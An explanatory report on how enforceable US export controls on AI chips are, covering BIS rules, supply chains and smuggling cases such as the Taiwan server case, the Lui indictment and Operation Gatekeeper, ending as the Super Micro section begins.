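# How enforceable are export controls on AI chips?

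## What do the chip export controls restrict, and how are they enforced?

US export controls on AI chips limit who outside the country may obtain the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence. They date from October 2022 and aim chiefly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Anyone who wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted buyer needs a licence from BIS, and for most of the time since October 2022 BIS has presumed that it would refuse licences for Chinese buyers. Large numbers of chips have still reached China through third countries and through front companies, which buy on behalf of hidden customers who could not lawfully buy the chips themselves. Most of what is publicly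 known about this trade comes from criminal charges that prosecutors have not yet proven in court.

### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training AI models (fitting them to data) and running them. The chips at issue are used in data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes them from gaming chips by their capacity for massive parallel processing and their high memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data. The best known is the H100, from the US designer Nvidia. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100.

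A single H100 chip is of little use for a large model. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, fills 2,000 gigabytes, so just holding the model takes 25 chips. Training requires far more chips. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 3,200 years and 10,000 chips about four months, and real runs take longer because chips never run at peak speed the whole time. The chips also have to exchange results constantly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across, say, many home computers, and concludes that governments can concentrate on data centres.

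Chips are attractive to regulators partly because of this need for quantity and partly because few companies produce them. According to CSIS, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. The official reason for the controls is military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology serves defence modernisation. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems.

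### How a chip comes under control

Every controlled product has an Export Control Classification Number. For AI chips the number is 3A090, and for computers and circuit boards that contain them it is 4A090, so mounting a restricted chip in a server does not free it. Classification depends mostly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) quotes the formula from the regulations:

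TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The factor of two is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip typically works about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so the calculation is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this value to define an H100-equivalent. The count excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

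*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the thresholds for two classes of controlled chips. A chip falls in the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than threefold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in this class if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. At a TPP of 1,600, that covers any chip of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips for the buyer to wire together. The second class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips using a similar combination of TPP and density.

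Whether a seller needs a licence for a controlled chip depends on where the chip is going and who is getting it. Before November 2026, shipments to about 40 countries required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). These include China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). A sale anywhere in the world also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

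The headquarters test has applied since 17 November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed, after questions from industry, that the agency was still enforcing it. In Singapore, for example, which was not among the 40 countries, a locally owned data centre could buy H100s without a licence until November 2026, but a Chinese company's subsidiary could not, even if it ordered the same servers. The licence requirement there depended on who owned the buyer, which is far easier to conceal than an address in China.

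### The rules by date

BIS has changed the controls often, and whether a given shipment was lawful depends on when it took place.

- October 2022: BIS introduces the first controls on advanced chips for China. They cover chips that exceed limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes as basically identical to the restricted models apart from slower connections and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. Their sale to China is legal.
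- October 2023: BIS drops the test of connection speed, adopts the thresholds described above, extends the licence requirement to more countries and adds the headquarters test. The A800 and H800 become restricted.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It would have required licences worldwide, with countries sorted into three tiers, and placed controls on the weights (the learned numerical values) of some advanced models. Companies were to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025. That same month BIS announced that it would not enforce it.
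- April 2025: The Trump administration restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds. By July, according to CSIS, it has reversed the decision.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. The rule that puts this into effect follows on 15 January 2026.
- November 2026: A new rule, in force from the 19th, extends the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for several countries and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

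The 2023 change affected enforcement as well as scope. Before it, Chinese companies could legally buy nearly equivalent chips and had little reason to smuggle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the revised definition captured the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. If so, the smuggling is partly a sign that the thresholds were well chosen.

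The H200 decision loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The chips still require a license, so diverting them to China remains illegal, and the easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal if, for example, a trader applies to send an H200 from Malaysia to China.

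### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC, makes the silicon, and a packaging company mounts it with its memory and tests the result. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to these foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain items made abroad with US technology or software.

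Deception is first possible at the foundry, which may not know who a design is really for. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained chips from TSMC through front companies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to do more checks. They must now presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless there are approved grounds for thinking otherwise.

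*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which finished chips reach customers. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. A third route runs through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered across the world, and the resellers supply the data centre.

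On the direct routes, the seller at least knows whose name is on the order and where the equipment is going. It can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Sellers start to lose track of equipment when a distributor passes it to a reseller, and they usually can't see where it goes once the reseller has sold it. From then on, foreign companies hold the records. Avellar and Grunewald think following chips past this point may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since investigators would need access to those companies' files and perhaps their buildings.

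BIS's own records are limited. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and licence applications name quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald note that these documents show the total shipped over time, not what is on a site today. The general record-keeping duties do not include inventory logs either. The filings would therefore not show that a warehouse that received a thousand chips in 2024 now holds only six hundred.

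Diversion means moving a controlled chip from its declared user or location to an unauthorised one, and smuggling is diversion across a border. Officials can look for both through end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and serve the declared purpose. Under proposals for location verification, the chip itself would help confirm where it is. Neither method can detect a Chinese customer who uses a chip remotely, over a network, without possessing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls depend on someone being able to verify use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but provide none of these abilities themselves.

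### Who is liable when a chip is resold

The EAR still apply to a chip after it has been sold and has left the United States. They cover reexport, which means shipping the chip from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sends restricted servers to Shenzhen without a licence therefore breaks US law, even if he has never dealt with an American. BIS can impose civil penalties on him on its own authority. To imprison him, the Department of Justice must obtain an indictment and then bring him before a US court, usually by extradition.

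Companies higher up the supply chain, such as Nvidia or the firm that built the servers, are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The definition in *Part 772* of the EAR, as quoted by the law firm GW Thompson Law, covers positive knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, and also "an awareness of a high probability" of it. Having reason to know is enough. Under BIS guidance, sellers must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, or red flags, and may not "self-blind" by shutting out relevant information. A seller would have an obvious reason to ask questions if a newly founded trading company ordered several hundred servers but could not name a data centre to put them in.

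It is less settled how much a seller must overlook before it "knows". In a case about cameras, BIS inferred that the seller, Unisol, had knowledge because another company had sent it a warning. GW Thompson Law asked whether a tip that the recipient may not have read should be enough. The trend has been towards a stricter reading. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution, announced in July 2025, with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The company pleaded guilty in the criminal case, and the parallel settlement with BIS depended on what it had reason to know. The November 2026 rule goes further for remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge should hold records of the checks the data centre made on the data centre's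 own customers.

The standard gives sellers mixed incentives. Ignoring a red flag is legally risky, but a seller that asks reasonable questions and receives plausible false answers is probably safe. The legal risk then falls on the reseller and the front company, which are harder for US authorities to reach and may shut down once the goods have moved.

### Three standards of success

Whether the controls are "enforceable" depends on what one expects of them, and arguments on the subject often slide between three expectations.

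The strictest standard for enforceability is that no chips leak at all. A single smuggled server breaches it, and no serious account describes the controls as meeting it. US policy has not required it either. BIS wrote in 2023 of "preventing or limiting" dangerous developments, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license some advanced chips for China.

A more forgiving standard allows leaks that are too small to matter. Frontier training takes thousands of chips working together, so a few hundred scattered among universities and small companies would change little, though they might matter more if added to an existing cluster. Applying this standard requires estimating the total that has leaked and comparing it with a baseline, such as China's legal supply or the computing power of American companies. Both figures are uncertain, and people who agree on them may still disagree about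 how large a leak has to be to matter.

The remaining standard is how much time and money a buyer must spend to evade the controls. Avellar and Grunewald consider an individual enforcement measure useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if it can be beaten. CSIS similarly writes that the policy as a whole can delay China's development of AI but not decisively block it. The relevant evidence is how much smuggled chips sell for compared with the list price, how long they take to arrive, and whether the buyer can get repairs and software support afterwards.

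Enforcement can meet one of the last two standards while failing the other. If smugglers delivered 200,000 chips a year at twice the normal price, the leak would be far too large to ignore, even though every buyer had paid double. If they delivered only 500 chips a year at the normal price, the controls would have failed as a deterrent, although the leak would be trivial.

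## Are AI chips small and valuable enough to smuggle easily?

A single AI chip is easy to smuggle, but the thousands needed to train large AI models are harder. One chip costs as much as a new car and fits in a backpack, and customs officers cannot open every backpack, so people often argue that the controls must fail. But anyone training large models usually buys the chips inside servers that are too heavy for one person to lift.

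### Price per kilogram

Nvidia sells the H100 as a card that plugs into a standard slot in an ordinary server. The card weighs 1.2 kilograms, according to a product brief from NVIDIA (2022), and measures 268 by 111 millimetres, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia also builds the H100 into a server called the DGX H100, which holds eight chips and weighs 130 kilograms, according to NVIDIA's specifications. A newer product, the GB200 NVL72, is a cabinet-sized rack with 72 chips of the later Blackwell generation. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists its version at 2.3 metres tall, and TechRadar puts the weight of Nvidia's at 1.36 tonnes.

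The data sheets give no prices, so the Nvidia prices below are round assumptions in line with figures widely quoted in 2023 and 2024. Prices in real deals varied considerably. The cocaine price is a rough US wholesale figure. The first row is a calculation for the die, the piece of silicon inside the chip. It uses the price of the whole card, which greatly overstates the die's value.

| Item | Size | Weight | Price | Price per kg |
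|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare H100 die | 814 mm² | about 1.5 g | $30,000 (price of the card) | $20 million |
| H100 card | 268 × 111 mm, two slots thick | 1.2 kg | $30,000 (2023–24) | $25,000 |
| Eight-chip DGX H100 server | 356 × 482 × 897 mm | 130 kg | $300,000 (2023–24) | $2,300 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1,068 × 600 × 2,299 mm | 1,360 kg | $3 million (2024) | $2,200 |
| Gold | 52 cm³ per kg | 1 kg | $4,000 an ounce (October 2025) | $129,000 |
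| Cocaine | varies | 1 kg | $30,000 (early 2020s) | $30,000 |
| iPhone 15 Pro | 147 × 71 × 8 mm | 187 g | $999 (September 2023) | $5,300 |

An H100 card is worth nearly as much per kilogram as cocaine and about a fifth as much as gold. A server containing the same kind of chip is worth less per kilogram than a smartphone, because its weight includes power supplies, fans, ordinary processors and a lot of metal. A DGX H100 weighs about 16 kilograms for each of its eight chips. The rack weighs more, at about 19 kilograms per chip, but its chips are newer and cost more, so the price per kilogram is nearly the same.

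The ranking would hold even if the assumed prices were far off. A DGX H100 would have to cost about $700,000 to match the phone's value per kilogram. A lighter server narrows the gap but does not close it. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* gives a weight of about 90 kilograms for one of its H100 servers, which works out to $3,300 per kilogram at a price of $300,000.

The figure for the bare die is striking but mostly irrelevant, because a die is useless until it is packaged, and few firms in the world can do that. A buyer with access to such a firm would have more reason to deceive the foundry, as Huawei allegedly did, than to smuggle dies by courier.

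The card is the lightest usable form of the chip, but it is poorly suited to training large models. Under Nvidia's brief, a card can have a fast direct link to only one neighbouring card. In the GB200 rack, fast links connect all 72 chips so that they can act as one, according to the user guide from NVIDIA (2025). Cards can still exchange data over an ordinary network, but more slowly. A Chinese laboratory that wants to train a frontier model therefore has good reason to buy complete servers, although cards would do for many smaller jobs.

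### The freight for 100,000 chips

A packaged DGX H100 weighs 170.45 kilograms (NVIDIA, 2023). A Boeing 777 freighter carries roughly 100 tonnes, the weight of nearly 600 of these systems. By comparison, manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year at around 200 grams each, or 240,000 tonnes before packaging.

| H100s | Servers | Tonnes | Boeing 777 freighter loads | Share of a year's smartphones, by weight |
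|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 21 | 0.2 | 0.009% |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 213 | 2.1 | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 2,131 | 21 | 0.9% |

Smartphones are only one kind of electronics, so the share of all electronics freight is smaller than the figures in the last column. Hong Kong's airport handled nearly five million tonnes of cargo in 2024. At that rate, it would handle servers containing 100,000 H100s in about four hours. Customs officers could not detect that many servers from the volume of freight alone, particularly if smugglers spread them over months and several ports.

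Couriers could not practically carry 100,000 H100s, even though the bare cards would weigh only 120 tonnes. A suitcase within the usual 23-kilogram airline limit might hold 15 cards with some padding, worth $450,000 at the assumed price. Each trip would be very profitable and hard to stop, but 10,000 cards would take 667 trips, and 100,000 would take 6,667.

A large shipment is tiny compared with world trade, but it is hard to keep secret. Someone has to store 1,250 crates, then book and pay for space to transport them. Smugglers on that scale need freight companies, which require documents listing the crates' contents and recipient.

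### Why inspectors have trouble recognising contraband

Several features of AI chips do make smuggling easier. The chips give off no radiation for detectors to pick up and no scent for dogs to follow. An X-ray of a crate containing a restricted server shows a server, which matches the shipping documents.

Smuggled chips also travel among legal shipments of goods that look the same and are often identical. Two identical servers may leave one warehouse for Singapore on the same day, one for a local bank and the other for a front company with a customer in Shenzhen. A customs officer who opened both crates could not tell which server was being smuggled. Officers can seize cocaine as soon as they find it because it is illegal almost everywhere along its route, but with an AI server they first have to establish where it is going next.

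Smugglers can disguise hardware that might be recognized. US prosecutors allege that people in the Super Micro case used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, GZERO Media reports, and Jacobs mentions unmarked boxes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Smugglers can also take chips out of a server, ship them separately and put them into another machine at the destination. That reduces the weight, but the buyer then needs a compatible chassis and someone who can install the chips.

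### "Too big to smuggle"

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle. He told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). In Fortune's fuller quotation, Huang said that a Grace Blackwell system, the family that includes the GB200 rack, weighed "nearly two tons" and that you would not be putting it "in your pocket or your backpack anytime soon".

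The quoted weight is slightly high, since the rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, or 1.5 US tons, but nobody could carry it through an airport. According to Nvidia's user guide, it uses about 120 kilowatts of power and has liquid cooling with leak sensors, as well as several separate networks for moving data and managing the equipment. A small company could not run one in a back office. Nvidia also says that smuggled servers receive no official support or software updates, so the buyer bears the risk of breakdowns.

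These obstacles are real, but they mainly affect the final user. The need for a proper data centre rules out amateurs, who are not the main concern. China has plenty of data centres with engineers, electricity and cooling, and a company that can run legally bought servers can probably run smuggled ones.

Huang's argument also relies on the heaviest product, a rack of 72 chips. Many restricted chips travel in eight-chip servers that weigh a tenth as much. People often confuse the two. GZERO Media, for example, describes machines with "just a handful of chips" that weigh several thousand pounds and are as big as a refrigerator, which fits the rack but not the server. Technicians can also pull out the rack's 18 trays, which hold four chips each, although a buyer would need the rest of the rack to get full performance.

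More importantly, weight is an obstacle only to someone who hides goods on their body or in their luggage. A rack weighs about as much as a small car, and ships carry cars across borders every day. In March 2026, after US prosecutors charged people linked to Super Micro, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks cited Huang's remark in a letter, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

### The 74 servers in Taiwan

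On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over the export of AI servers to China. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the case involved 74 servers and Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H100. GZERO Media puts the servers' value at roughly $40 million.

Some reports count eight defendants, but *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) explains that eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, while a ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations in court. One defendant, the distributor's general manager, has admitted the offence, according to *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

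Prosecutors say the scheme started with getting the servers. Nvidia and Super Micro sold them only to customers Nvidia had approved, who had to name the end user and agree not to resell. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, which summarises the prosecutors' press release, adds that anyone who ordered eight or more at a time also had to accept a site visit. One approved customer, a Taiwanese server trader, declared in September 2025 that it would use the servers itself, in space rented from a telecoms company's data centre.

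Prosecutors say no such arrangement existed. A manager at the telecoms company allegedly helped the trader appear to be renting a machine room, and a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch allegedly knew that the "lease" was only a price quotation but hid this from Nvidia's reviewers, according to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. The distributor advanced the purchase money, so Super Micro did not examine where the trader's funds came from. Super Micro then approved the sale of 130 servers. Two of its employees allegedly knew that the servers were going to China and collected sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

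After that, the machines left Taiwan as freight. UDN gives the sequence:

- On 20 January 2026, 16 servers went directly to China.
- On 30 January, 26 went to Indonesia and from there to China.
- In two shipments in February, another 24 took the Indonesian route.
- From the final delivery, eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then mainland China.
- The last 56 were due to leave for Japan when customs officers asked for a Taiwanese export licence for strategic goods. The exporter's false documents then came to light, and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

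UDN also reports that Taiwan's coast guard first came across the trade by accident, while it was investigating drug smuggling.

The servers' weight seems to have made little difference. If each weighed about as much as a packaged DGX H100, all 74 came to 12.6 tonnes and the largest consignment that got through weighed about 4.4 tonnes, while a standard shipping container can carry more than 20. The operation relied on forklifts and containers, according to a New York Times account cited by GZERO Media. The case involved servers, not the racks Huang had in mind, so it does not show that anyone has smuggled a complete rack. But the 16 servers that allegedly went straight to China would have weighed about twice as much as a rack.

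The value of the shipments is less certain than their number. GZERO Media's figure of $40 million implies $540,000 per server, while Stan notes that no official value was available. Earlier in the investigation, the Taiwanese report *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見* (林, 2026) put the market value of some 50 servers at more than NT$560 million, or around $350,000 each. Prosecutors gave a more exact figure for the gain, which Lianhe Zaobao reports as $21.2 million on the 74 servers after purchase costs, or about $287,000 each.

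### Why nuclear material is easier to guard

Small size alone does not make a product impossible to control. Nuclear material is guarded even though the amount needed for a bomb is small. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, puts that amount at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, which takes up about 400 cubic centimetres, a little more than a can of soft drink. The same weight of H100 cards is six cards, too few to train a model of any importance.

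Governments have kept much tighter control over plutonium than over chips. One reason is that plutonium is radioactive, so border detectors can find it, although detection has limits because shielding can hide weakly radioactive material such as highly enriched uranium. It probably matters more that plutonium has few lawful holders. It is kept at a small number of known facilities whose operators keep accounts of it, and inspectors check those accounts against the physical stock. There is also no ordinary retail trade in which a missing kilogram could be resold as second-hand stock.

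Chips have almost none of these protections. Thousands of companies own them legally, and resellers trade them. As Avellar and Grunewald pointed out, US export records do not show what is on a site today. A chip's size does not prevent governments from keeping nuclear-style accounts, but doing so would be expensive because there are so many chips and owners. A useful system could tolerate more errors than a nuclear one, since a missing server is a much smaller problem than a missing bomb's worth of plutonium.

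### Portability or paperwork?

Portability matters mostly because it makes detours cheap. At $10 per kilogram, a high rate for air freight, flying a packaged eight-chip server from one country to the next costs about $1,700, and a route with three flights costs about $5,100. That is less than 2 percent of the gain per server that prosecutors allege in the Taiwan case. If servers weighed ten times as much, the three flights would cost $51,000, and the scheme would still have made a lot of money. Sea freight would cost even less.

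AI chips are small enough that people also smuggle a few cards at a time in their luggage, and no customs service is likely to stop this completely. A university group or a small company could get what it needs that way.

Smugglers use false paperwork to move larger quantities. In the Taiwanese case, the trader needed a false statement about the end user to get any servers, then a fake machine room for the inspection, then false export documents. A request for one more document stopped the last 56 servers. US prosecutors describe a similar method in the case of Greg Lui, a California businessman arrested over more than $300 million of servers. He allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with papers that gave a false destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. At $300,000 each, that would be about 1,000 servers, weighing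 170 tonnes.

Prosecuted cases are not a fair sample, because schemes with invoices and customs forms leave evidence, while a courier who walks through an airport with a few cards may leave none. The court record therefore probably understates hand-carrying. But the amount hand-carrying could add is limited, since the freight figures imply that it would take hundreds of suitcases to match a couple of plane-loads of servers. Better border scanners would do little to stop smuggling in the quantities that matter for frontier training. The seller's checks on the buyer come earlier and can keep a smuggler from getting the chips at all.

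## How have restricted chips reached China?

Most of the smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have described resemble the Taiwanese server case. A company that may lawfully own the chips orders them, and the seller ships them to a country for which it needs no licence. Someone then changes the papers or labels and sends the chips on to China, where dealers can sell them without breaking local law. The details vary. In one of the four large cases below, smugglers allegedly disguised the chips in warehouses around New York, and in another the suspect is a cloud company with real data centres.

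Two people in these cases have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors' claims about the other defendants are still allegations, and one of the companies, Megaspeed, is under investigation but has not been charged.

### From the order to the resale

Smugglers need a buyer whose name will pass the seller's checks. Some buyers are working computer businesses, while others exist mainly on paper. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. According to Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, they allegedly bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, and the suppliers received payment by wire from China.

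The chips then go to a country to which they can be exported without a licence. Until November 2026, exports to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence for most buyers. The first leg therefore looks lawful, and would be if the buyer's statements were true. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

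Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed licences to send high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. That closes the most common version of this step, but smugglers can still use other countries. The defendants in Taiwan allegedly already sent servers through Japan, and one of the American schemes used Canada.

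The goods are disguised at the stopover, or sometimes before it. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others, may ship the same crate again under a new description. Workers may also cover the manufacturer's labels or move the equipment into plain boxes.

Restricted chips are sold openly inside China. Selling them is not illegal there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The study collects newspaper investigations of the market. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be one and a half to two times the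 manufacturer's price. In one deal the study lists, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million.

Some Chinese users bypass dealers and buy through their own shell companies. American agents have no power to raid a dealer's shop or inspect a user's data centre in China, so they have to intercept the chips before they arrive or use documents to trace them afterwards.

### The Lui case

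The charges against Greg Lui, mentioned earlier, describe a simple version of the basic route. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles that sells computer equipment. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Agents arrested him two days later.

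Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought more than $300 million worth of servers containing Nvidia's H100 and older A100 chips. They allegedly gave the manufacturers documents naming acceptable users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers from there to China. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

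One order shows how prosecutors pieced the route together. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors allege that one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone on to China. If so, an official in the transit country knew about the diversion long before anyone filed charges in California. The order accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the alleged total, and prosecutors have disclosed much less about the rest.

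The payments are also odd because the shipping companies, which customers normally pay to carry goods, were allegedly paying for the goods. Kovar reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

Lui has not been convicted, and reporters initially could not find a lawyer to speak for him. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* quotes Nvidia as saying the case showed that smuggling was "a losing proposition". Nvidia also said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

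### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas, produced what the local US attorney called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million came by wire from China. The US attorney said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) that Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets.

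The scheme stands out because the purchase took place inside the United States. The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed it from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, which would have meant that no export license was needed. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped.

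The second order was larger, at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. The buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. When the first 32 boards reached Atlanta in February 2025, BIS agents detained them. CyberScoop reports that the shipment carried "incorrect and misclassified shipping information".

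Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in the city, used a group chat to direct workers there. They covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a fake company, and the paperwork described the chips as adapters. Investigators found five shipments that had passed through the warehouses and say the goods went to Canada, and probably from there to China.

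In early May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent arrived two days later, and BIS quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and on 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. A second defendant, Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the goods before payment. After the inspectors compared the relabelled chips with photographs, the money was wired to a government-controlled account and the smugglers came to collect the chips with three lorries. Agents then detained the goods again.

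Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and The Wire China reported in March 2026 that they would face a jury in Houston. A court was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part.

The $160 million figure includes failed attempts. Hsu had agreed to buy about 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 believed to have reached China. The operation therefore stopped most of the trade it uncovered. It did not catch everyone involved, since two of the loads bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts, and the court documents refer to participants whom prosecutors have not charged. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many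 similar schemes there were, given that this one took place in the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore.

### Super Micro

The largest indictment so far concerns the server builder Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

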